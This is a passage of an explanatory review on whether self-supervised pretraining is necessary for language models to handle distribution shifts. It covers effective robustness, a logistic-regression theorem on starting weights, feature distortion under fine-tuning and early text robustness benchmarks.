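# Is self-supervised pretraining necessary for language models to handle out-of-distribution inputs?

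## What is compared, and how robustness is measured

Self-supervised pretraining is the usual first stage in building a language model. A neural network learns to predict hidden or upcoming words in a large body of ordinary text that no one has annotated. Developers then adapt the network to a particular task. One argument for pretraining is that it often helps models handle unfamiliar inputs. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews often handles tweets better if it was pretrained. It is harder to tell whether pretraining is necessary, because the answer depends on which models one compares and how one measures their performance on unfamiliar inputs.

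### Models, labels and pretraining

In this literature, a language model is broadly a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes a prediction, such as the next word or a category like "positive". Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A label is a right answer that someone has attached to an example, such as a reader's mark of "positive" on a review or a translator's French version of an English sentence. Labels cost money, so labelled datasets are small compared with the amount of text in the world.

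Self-supervised pretraining needs no labelled examples because it takes the right answers from the text itself. BERT, an influential model from Google, learned by guessing words deleted from sentences, while the GPT models learned by predicting the next word. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on labelled examples of the task. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), most state-of-the-art language systems now rely on self-supervised pretraining. Models without it are therefore mostly used in research, to find out what pretraining contributes.

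### Five training regimes

Studies of pretraining compare at least five kinds of model, which differ in what the network has learned before any training on the task. Papers often group them into just two, "pretrained" and "without pretraining".

| Regime | Starting weights | Unlabelled text | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random | None | The task's own examples |
| Fixed word vectors | Ready-made vectors for single words; everything else random | A large outside corpus, but only to make the vectors | The task's own examples |
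| Self-pretraining | Learned by predicting words in the task's inputs | The task's own input texts | The task's own examples |
| Supervised pretraining | Learned on another labelled task | None | Another task's examples, such as translation pairs, then the task's own |
| Self-supervised pretraining on an outside corpus | Learned by predicting words in that corpus | Books, Wikipedia or the web | The task's own examples |

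Word vectors cause the most confusion. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that stands for a word, and the programs word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) compute such lists from raw text, so that words with similar neighbours receive similar numbers. No person labels anything. Xiao and Zhu count these vectors as large-scale unsupervised training and credit them with part of the revival of pretraining. The scale can be startling, too. One widely used set of GloVe vectors comes from 840 billion tokens of text, whereas BERT's pretraining corpus held only a few billion words. So a model that starts from GloVe is not a supervised-only model, although several comparisons from 2020 use such models as their baseline without pretraining. What it lacks is any prior training in how words combine: each word gets one vector whatever its context, and the layers that turn a string of vectors into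 a judgement start from random weights. ("Fixed" is a loose name, since many researchers go on adjusting the vectors during training.)

Self-pretraining means pretraining a network only on text from its downstream task. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) joined the input texts of a labelled dataset in random order, trained a randomly initialised network on word prediction over that text, and then fine-tuned it on the same examples with their labels. They compared the result with a randomly initialised network trained only on the labelled examples, and with one pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Because the self-pretrained network has seen no text from outside the task, any gain over the network without pretraining must come from the word prediction training, not from knowledge in a large corpus.

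Supervised pretraining also has two stages, but the first uses labelled data instead of unlabelled text. In Xiao and Zhu's illustration, a network first learns to classify sentences as positive or negative. Its developers then replace the final classification layer and train the network to distinguish subjective sentences from objective ones. One drawback is that larger networks need more labels for the first stage. But because such a network is pretrained without self-supervision, it is an important comparison for testing any claim that self-supervision is necessary.

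### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution here is a source of examples, defined by which texts appear, how often, and with what labels. The reference distribution is the source of the task's training examples. When the model must later handle inputs from a different distribution, the difference is called a distribution shift, and those inputs are called out-of-distribution.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, describe shifts by splitting the probability of an input x together with its label y into two factors:

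p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input. Either can change. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) further divides changes in the inputs into shifts that introduce new kinds of input and shifts that only alter how often existing kinds occur.

A shift that changes only frequencies is an in-support shift, because every test input could reasonably have come from the reference distribution. Suppose 90% of the restaurant reviews in a training set are positive and 90% of the hotel reviews are negative. A model can score well on this data by detecting whether a review is about a hotel. If the test data reverses these proportions, it still contains nothing new, because the training source also produced some positive hotel reviews. But a model that relies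 on the link between hotels and complaints will do badly, because that link is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in general.

An out-of-support shift introduces inputs that could not reasonably have come from the reference distribution, so the model has to extrapolate. For example, a classifier trained on restaurant reviews in standard English might have to classify tweets about phone batteries, with slang, hashtags and words that were not in its training data.

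The word "reasonably" matters in both definitions because support depends on the kind of text rather than on exact strings. Almost no review recurs word for word, so nearly every test text would fall outside a support defined by exact strings. Whether a kind of text is in support is a matter of judgement and of degree. If contented hotel guests wrote only one in a hundred thousand training reviews, their reviews would technically be in support but nearly absent from the training data.

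Another problem arises when the correct label for the same input changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A classifier that sees only the phrase cannot be right in both domains, and they point out that it is then unclear what good generalisation would mean. The usual fix is to fine-tune again on the new domain or to add the domain to the input, for example by putting "software review" before the phrase. Hupkes and colleagues call this case "label shift" or "concept shift". Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead use "label shift" for a change in how often each class occurs, which is normally an in-support shift.

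Pretrained models also involve a third distribution, the pretraining corpus, but "out-of-distribution" refers only to the labelled task data. A tweet can be unlike anything in a set of restaurant reviews but ordinary in a web crawl, so a test that is new to a model trained from scratch may resemble text that a pretrained model has already been trained on.

### Natural language inference and MNLI

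Much of the evidence on language comes from one task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The standard dataset is MNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. For example, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" with the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" is labelled contradiction. The premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" is labelled neutral, though one of the five annotators chose entailment.

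Williams and colleagues took the premises from existing text and paid crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This makes the three labels about equally common, so blind guessing is right about a third of the time. The data also reflect the writers' habits. For example, 48% of the development pairs that contain a negation are labeled contradiction.

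MultiNLI includes a test of unfamiliar input. Its premises come from ten genres, but the training set covers only five: fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The "matched" test set uses these five genres, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five, which include fundraising letters, face-to-face conversation and the report of the 9/11 commission. ESIM, the strongest baseline in 2017, scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones. When Williams and colleagues tested the same network on SNLI, an older inference dataset with premises from image captions, it scored 60.7%, compared with 86.7% for an ESIM trained on SNLI. A change of genre therefore doesn't always make the test harder, and performance on the mismatched set alone is weak evidence of robustness. All the neural baselines in that paper started from pretrained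 GloVe word vectors, so none of these figures describes a model trained from scratch.

### Why a raw drop in accuracy misleads

A fair measure of robustness has to remove the effect of a model's accuracy on the reference data, which is a confounder. Two simpler measures are the drop in accuracy from reference data to shifted data, and accuracy on the shifted data alone. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which these two measures rank models differently. One model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points where the first loses five. Its one-point lead may come entirely from its higher accuracy on the reference data rather than from robustness.

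Removal is possible because of a regularity known as accuracy on the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's shifted accuracy against its reference accuracy. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10.2, a later reconstruction of it, the fit over 1,060 models had an R² of 0.997, which means that reference accuracy accounted for nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies but kept models on the line.

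The trend is closest to a straight line after the accuracies are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a linear trend in raw percentages has to bend somewhere. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The probit function maps the range from 0 to 100% onto all real numbers, with 50% becoming 0, 90% about 1.28 and 97% about 1.88.

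They also offer a simple model of why a line should appear. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ separates them. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its probit accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Suppose the shift then multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. The new probit accuracy is α/γ times the old one, plus a term from the push that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Every classifier therefore lands near one line of slope α/γ, provided that its weights are independent of the direction of the push. Pretraining could break that condition, because the pretraining data may contain information about the direction of the shift, and a model that has learned it can end up above the line.

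### Effective robustness

The height above the line is the measure that Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. In the version that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to study pretraining, the calculation begins with a set of models trained from scratch on the reference data. One fits a line through their probit accuracies,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b,

and then, for the model of interest, subtracts the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the one observed:

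effective robustness = observed shifted accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b).

This example uses invented values of a = 1 and b = −0.5, and a pretrained model with 90% reference accuracy. The probit of 0.90 is 1.28, subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is about 78.3%. A model trained from scratch that has the same reference accuracy should therefore score about 78.3% on the shifted data. If the pretrained model scores 84%, it has 5.7 points of effective robustness. If it scores 78.3%, it has none, even if weaker models score much lower.

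The raw drop is an unreliable measure of robustness. On the same invented line, a model at 70% on the reference data would fall to about 51%, a loss of 19 points. A model at 97% would fall to about 91.6%, a loss of only about 5.4 points, even though both models have an effective robustness of zero.

A model can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on both the reference and shifted tests, as long as its reference accuracy falls faster. Taori and colleagues found this in image classifiers hardened against tiny malicious changes to pixels. On one test with video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but among those of one common architecture, the hardening had cut shifted accuracy by 8.5 points. The researchers advise also reporting relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes.

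Reference and shifted accuracy can also fail to follow a line, which leaves no baseline to subtract. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% reference accuracy had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The baseline is also harder to build for text than for images. Krishna and colleagues got 65.5% on MNLI from a small network with random starting weights and 82.3% from the same architecture after pretraining on books and Wikipedia. With a gap that wide, the line has to be extended well beyond the accuracies of the models it was fitted to, so the result depends on the assumption that it stays straight.

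Papers do not always measure effective robustness from the same baseline. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to language, testing more than 350 models with the question-answering dataset SQuAD as the reference and 15 other datasets as the shifts. Its baseline is a line fitted to pretrained models after full fine-tuning, so a model that scores zero is as robust as an ordinary fine-tuned model. The results can therefore rank ways of adapting a pretrained model, but they do not measure how much robustness the pretraining itself added.

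Accuracy is still a confounder in newer models. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same questions in 24 variants each, with rewordings, different worked examples and stray characters, and measured how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency. Rewording a question is a much milder change than moving to a new domain, and some of the link is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right can't vary its answers much. But on film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, chance agreement would give a consistency of only 33% to 54%, and the models reached 81% to 94%. Accuracy did not always predict consistency. Two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model were one point apart in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but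 were consistent on 78% and 56% of them.

### Helpful and necessary

Showing that pretraining helps requires different evidence from showing that it is necessary. Researchers can show whether it helps by training the same architecture on the same labels, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones, and comparing the results on out-of-distribution data. Pretraining is necessary only if no alternative works as well, so a single model that reaches the same accuracy on that data without self-supervised pretraining shows that it is unnecessary for that task. A poor result from training from scratch is only weak evidence that pretraining is necessary, since more labels or a better training procedure might have closed the gap.

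Accuracy on the line gives some idea of which alternatives to pretraining are worth trying. When Miller and colleagues trained models on subsets ranging from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the models moved along the line and stayed on it. So if a pretrained model sits on the line, training on more labelled examples from the same source could, in principle, match its lead on shifted data. If it sits above the line, more of the same labels should not be enough, and a model without pretraining would need something else, such as labels from other tasks or a training procedure that deals with the shift directly.

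## How starting weights decide behaviour outside the training data

A pretrained model and one trained from scratch differ only in their starting weights if they share an architecture and a set of labelled examples. If the pretrained model is above the accuracy line, its starting weights must have determined some part of its behaviour that the labelled examples did not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved which part that is for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and then tested whether large image classifiers follow the same pattern.

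### The theorem for logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each input feature one weight. The score of an input x is the weighted sum w·x, and the model predicts a positive label when the score is above zero. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) turns the score into a probability. With labels y equal to +1 or −1, training minimises the loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y w·x)),

where the sum runs over the labelled examples.

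The theorem assumes that all the training inputs lie in a subspace W_ref with fewer dimensions than the full input space, so the training data have no component in some directions. In a classifier that counts words, each word missing from the training set is one such direction. The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which requires the two classes to overlap a little. If a linear boundary separated them perfectly, larger weights would always lower the loss.

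The proof turns on the gradient, the vector that tells the algorithm how to change the weights:

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

Each term in the gradient is a training input x multiplied by a number that depends on the labels and the current weights. The training inputs all lie in W_ref, and any sum of multiples of vectors in W_ref is also in W_ref, so the gradient is too. Gradient descent only subtracts multiples of this gradient, so it can change the weights only in directions within W_ref. Any component of the starting weights perpendicular to W_ref never changes. It also has no effect on the training loss, because its product with every training input is zero.

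Within W_ref, the starting point makes no difference. The loss there is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, so it has a single lowest point, w*_ref. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent reaches that point from any start. The final weights are therefore

ŵ = w*_ref + proj(w_init),

where proj(w_init) is the projection of the starting weights onto the orthogonal complement of W_ref, the set of directions perpendicular to every training input. The labelled data alone fix the score of every input in W_ref. Starting weights matter only for inputs that have some component outside it.

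### A two-dimensional example

Suppose inputs have two features, and the training set has four examples at the point (1, 0), three positive and one negative. W_ref is then the first axis. The loss, 3 log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + log(1 + e^(w₁)), is lowest when the predicted probability of a positive label is 3/4, the observed fraction. This happens at w₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, whatever the starting weights. The second weight keeps its starting value throughout training because the second feature is zero in every example.

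At the test point (1, −2) the score is w₁ − 2w₂, so the second weight now matters.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, −2) | Probability of a positive label at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| (0, 1) | (1.10, 1) | 1.10 | −0.90 | 29% |
| (0, −1) | (1.10, −1) | 1.10 | 3.10 | 96% |

The three models give the same predictions everywhere on the first axis, so testing on data like the training data could not distinguish them. If the true label at (1, −2) is negative, only the model that started at (0, 1) classifies it correctly. The model that started at (0, −1) does worse than the one that started at zero, because it gives the wrong label a probability of 96%. Pretraining helps here only if what it implies about the second feature holds in the new task.

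Starting weights can cause harmful behaviour in real networks too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hadi Salman and colleagues with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs that includes a tennis ball class. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, the network was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was not.

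The theorem depends on whether an input lies in W_ref, the subspace the training inputs span, which isn't quite the same as whether it lies in the support of the training distribution. W_ref includes points such as (1000, 0) and (−5, 0), which most people would call out-of-support, yet the starting weights don't affect predictions there. A small training set may also fail to span the distribution it was drawn from, and then the starting weights affect predictions on ordinary test inputs too. Treating "outside the subspace" as "outside the support" is therefore an analogy, and it needs evidence from real networks.

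### The ImageNet experiments

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first measured the effective robustness of 55 existing models that had been pretrained and fine-tuned. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts, based here on 78 classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same classes, some pretrained models were well above the predicted accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs that closely resembles the original, no model exceeded it by more than 1.80 points. The largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, so a lack of scale is unlikely to explain the small gains on ImageNet-V2.

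Sketches and photographs differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also built four shifts by editing ImageNet themselves.

| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Kind of shift | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label frequency | 500 classes supply 20% of images, the other 500 supply 80% | Proportions reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
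| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Vertical flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The baseline was a vision transformer trained from scratch, with its accuracy measured at different points in training. The pretrained models were two transformers of the same size, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The two tint shifts are the most informative comparison because their shifted images are made in the same way. They differ in whether the labelled data already contained tints, and whether those tints were linked to the labels. Pretraining helped with new tints, but not with tints that the labelled data had made misleading.

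The result for in-support shifts held at most strengths of the bias, but not when 90% of the reference images had their class's own tint. Pretrained models then gained some effective robustness, perhaps because randomly tinted images were so rare that handling them was close to extrapolation. Pretrained text models likewise learn more from a few minority examples.

Testing the idea on natural shifts is harder, because a real dataset usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell reference images from shifted ones and used its probabilities to estimate

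p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] · [p(shift) / p(ref)],

which is how much likelier an image x is under the reference distribution than under the shifted one. They counted an image as out-of-support if this ratio was below 0.2. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pretrained models had far more effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. The gap shrank but stayed large after the researchers reweighted the images so that both groups were equally difficult for the baseline models.

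This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the synthetic shifts. Only 162 sketches counted as in-support, compared with 50,727 out-of-support, and a single model's accuracy on 162 images has a standard error of up to about four percentage points. The threshold is also generous, since an image counts as out-of-support even if it is only five times more likely in the shifted data than in the original data. That may be why 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images counted as out-of-support, even though pretraining gave very little effective robustness on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 is difficult because it has a larger share of hard examples rather than unfamiliar ones.

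### The rule of thumb and its limits

Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded from these results, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but does not correct biases in the labelled data. If that is right, a larger pretraining corpus will not stop a fine-tuned model from using a spurious correlation, and developers also need a debiasing method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried combining pretraining with debiasing on satellite images and on hair colour in portraits. Pretraining does not always help a model extrapolate, and in the tennis-ball network it made extrapolation worse.

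The rule applies to models that have been thoroughly fine-tuned. CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning, given the class names as text. When researchers fine-tuned this classifier with a very low learning rate or for only a few epochs (passes through the data), it kept substantial effective robustness, even to the spurious tint, because it had changed too little to absorb much of the bias. But it was less accurate on both reference and shifted images than a fully fine-tuned model. Averaging an untuned model with its fine-tuned version can also preserve some of this robustness. This exception matters for language models because people now often use them through prompts alone, without fine-tuning on a biased dataset.

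The experiments also provide little evidence about self-supervision. CLIP learned from human-written captions, and some of the 55 ImageNet models were pretrained with image labels. So the results support the claim that starting weights matter outside the training data, but they don't show that good starting weights require unlabelled data.

### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

In logistic regression, whatever the starting weights contribute outside W_ref survives training intact. A deep network gives no such assurance. Its lower layers turn the input into features, its last layer (the head) turns the features into a prediction, and full fine-tuning changes both at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied the consequences in a two-layer linear model,

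f(x) = v · (Bx),

where the matrix B computes the features and the vector v is the head. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes B and trains only v.

The gradient for B, like the gradient in logistic regression, is a combination of training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along directions that occur in the training data but not along directions perpendicular to them. Because the same head is used for both, it adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

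An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has already found the right feature, x₁ + x₂, so B = (1, 1) and the ideal head is v = 2. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with y = 2.

- Linear probing raises the head from 0 to 2 and recovers the whole rule.
- Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 raises the head and the first entry of B together. With very small steps, the difference b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so the model fits the example at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The second entry of B is still 1. The learned rule is y = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is perfect on the training example but gives 1.25 instead of 2 at (0, 1).

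Kumar and colleagues tested a remedy called LP-FT, which trains the head first (linear probing) and then fine-tunes the whole model. In the example, linear probing already brings the error to zero, so the fine-tuning stage has no gradient and changes nothing. They proved that this holds more generally in the linear model if the pretrained features are perfect. They have no such proof for imperfect features, where the evidence for LP-FT is experimental.

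Ordinary fine-tuning has a proven lower bound on its error outside the span of the training data. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. It grows with the distance between the starting head and the ideal one. It weakens as the pretrained features get worse, and is uninformative when they are poor enough.

Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained image networks and tested them on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on reference data and 59.3% on shifted data. Linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%, and LP-FT beat both with 85.7% and 68.9%. Linear probing's lead over full fine-tuning on shifted data was widest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where it scored 79.7% against 55.5%. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two shifts, ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, whose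 makers had tried to reproduce the original data.

Measurements of the features give mixed support to the explanation. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as expected, but they still moved 89% as far as those of reference images, whereas in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs should not move at all. LP-FT had a much clearer effect, moving both kinds of features by about 0.001.

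However, preserving features does not address bias. In synthetic experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, LP-FT gave no higher effective robustness than ordinary fine-tuning on the in-support shifts.

### Does the argument carry over to text?

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, took the theory of feature distortion to a language model. They studied RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 13 text classification datasets. Their tool was the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by a function that is linear in small changes to its weights. Under this approximation, a short period of training changes the output for a test input x by

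f(x) − f₀(x) = η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) δᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the error on training example xᵢ, and Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a step on xᵢ moves the output for x. If Θ is close to zero for every training example, the test input keeps the output it had at the start.

This resembles the theorem for logistic regression, except that Θ depends on the pretrained weights, whereas the training inputs alone determine W_ref. Pretraining therefore helps to determine which test inputs the labelled data affect. It could change a network's behaviour even on inputs like those in the training data, which the theorem rules out for logistic regression. The near-zero results on ImageNet's in-support shifts hold for the networks and shifts tested, but language models could behave differently.

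Tomihari and Sato used the same approximation to explain why LP-FT disturbs a language model less. After linear probing, the errors δᵢ are smaller, so the features receive smaller updates. Linear probing also enlarges the head's weights, whose overall size rose from about 1 to about 25 on CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset. A larger head turns a small change in the features into a large change in the output, so the features don't have to change as much.

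LP-FT raised accuracy modestly, from 74.7% to 76.8% on RTE, another inference dataset, and from 92.4% to 94.5% on SST-2, a set of film reviews. It did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on a test of grammatical acceptability and a test of paraphrase. Tomihari and Sato also trained on Amazon reviews and tested on sentiment datasets from other sources, where LP-FT beat full fine-tuning. However, LP-FT also made the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning, though rescaling the outputs reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points respectively.

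The analogy with images is weaker for RTE. The theory of feature distortion assumes that the pretrained features are already good enough for a linear head. This was nearly true in the image experiments, where linear probing scored only about two points below full fine-tuning on reference data. On RTE's ordinary test data, linear probing reached just 57.7%, 17 points below full fine-tuning, so RoBERTa's features evidently needed considerable adjustment to support inference.

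Tomihari and Sato compared ways of adapting one pretrained model and did not include a model trained from scratch. Their results support linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) for text, but do not test the rule of thumb. Their kernel analysis is also an approximation and covers only one pass through the training data.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Among all the weights that minimise the loss, logistic regression ends at those nearest the start in Euclidean distance. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a slightly richer model that predicts a number from d features, only s of which matter. Each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights, βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. Gradient descent on this model also ends at the solution nearest the start, but distance is measured by a Bregman divergence.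 In the limiting case that the paper studies, a pretrained feature adds nothing to this distance if its coefficient keeps the same sign, whatever its new size, while each new feature adds an amount proportional to the size of its coefficient.

This preference saves labels. If pretraining has found all but m of the s relevant features, with the right signs and no false ones, then fine-tuning on noise-free data needs a number of examples of the order of

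s + m log d.

With 10,000 features, of which 20 matter, the formula gives about 204 if pretraining has found none of the 20 and about 66 if it has found 15. These are not literal sample sizes, because the formula leaves out a constant, but their ratio shows how much pretraining reduces the number of labelled examples needed. In this model pretraining helps but isn't necessary, since enough labelled examples recover the same answer from an uninformative start. Pretraining also helps on ordinary test data, because when there are fewer training examples than features, even a test input from the reference distribution lies partly outside the span of the training set.

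Mistakes inherited from pretraining are harder to remove. Declèves and colleagues also studied noisy data, stopping training before the model began to fit the noise. With enough data and a strong enough signal, fine-tuning corrects relevant features that started with the wrong sign and finds the missing ones. But irrelevant features from pretraining can survive, much like the sensitivity to tennis balls.

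Pretraining may also have no effect on the fine-tuned model. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied a similar model but reset its predictions to zero before fine-tuning, so that only the learned features carried over. They measured how much the final solution depends on the pretrained features, on a scale from 0 to −1 (full dependence), and how strongly training favours solutions with few active features, on a scale from 1 (strongest preference) to 2. The sum of the two numbers cannot fall below 1. Full dependence on pretrained features therefore rules out any preference for solutions with few active features, and a network can combine the two properties only partially.

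The scale of the weights before pretraining, the balance between layers and the scale of the new head together decide how much a network reuses its pretrained features and how much it learns new ones. Some settings give a useful compromise between the two, but with others, such as a very large new head, fine-tuning proceeds as if pretraining had never happened. Anguita and colleagues tested this by pretraining an image network on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning it on the other two. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the weights reduced it. These results show that scale affects how much a network gains from pretraining, but they don't measure how well it extrapolates, because the tests used ordinary test data.

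*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extending a language model's pretraining can lower its performance after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. The paper's explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to later changes.

All of these results concern models whose weights change during adaptation. A large language model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved a guarantee for transformers pretrained on many regression problems. The part of their error bound that depends on the shift is proportional to

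√((χ² + 1) · E),

where χ² measures how far the mix of test problems departs from the pretraining mix, and E is the transformer's shortfall from the best possible predictor on the pretraining mix. A larger network with more pretraining data can bring E as close to zero as one likes, and the shift then stops mattering. But χ² is infinite if the test includes problems that pretraining could never have produced, and the guarantee then disappears.

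This result is compatible with the rule of thumb, even though pretraining here gives robustness to in-support shifts, because the two papers define "support" differently. Ma and colleagues mean the range of problems in pretraining, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues mean the range of labelled examples used for fine-tuning. The transformer in Ma and colleagues' theory also isn't trained further on a biased dataset. Its pretraining problems come with their answers, so the procedure is closer to supervised pretraining than to predicting words in raw text.

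*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) considers prompts outside the pretraining support. In Indian English, for example, "please revert with the numbers" is a request for a reply, but "revert" may have appeared in a model's pretraining data mostly in discussions of code, where it means "undo". If an instruction never accompanied the intended task in the pretraining data, those data do not determine how the model should treat it. The response then depends on how the trained network happens to extend what it learned, just as the second weight in the two-dimensional example depends on the starting weights.

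Examples in the prompt can make up for an unfamiliar instruction. If the same instruction applies to all N examples, its misleading effect stays fixed while the evidence from the examples accumulates. In the idealised model Tong and colleagues analysed, the error then shrinks in proportion to e^(−αN) for some positive α. A real network adds its own error, which may not shrink. If each example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, the misleading effects can accumulate too, and more examples may not help. A task wholly absent from pretraining is harder still, because no number of examples can identify it among the tasks the model knows. In this theory, the model can do the task only if someone supplies a plan that breaks it into familiar steps, and the errors from those steps add up.

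## Changes of topic, style and source

In image experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pretraining helped mainly with inputs that the labelled data did not cover. If language models follow the same pattern, pretraining should help them most with text on a new topic or from a new kind of writer. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported the best-known early test of this prediction and broadly supported it. But the comparison varied several factors at once, and later work has only partly separated their effects.

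### The 2020 benchmark

The benchmark used seven English datasets. To create a shift, the researchers either paired two similar datasets or split one dataset using its metadata.

- **Film reviews.** SST-2 contains short excerpts from professional critics, and IMDb contains full-length reviews by the public. Models trained on one and were tested on the other.
- **Restaurant reviews.** Yelp reviews, split into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants.
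- **Product reviews.** Amazon reviews with star ratings, split into five kinds of clothing plus music and films, with 50,000 reviews in each category.
- **Sentence similarity.** STS-B asks how close two sentences are in meaning. Two of its sources are news (Headlines and MSRpar) and two are captions (Images and MSRvid).
- **Reading comprehension.** ReCoRD has questions about news articles, split into CNN and the *Daily Mail*.
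- **Inference.** Models trained on MNLI's telephone conversations, then faced its letters and face-to-face conversations.

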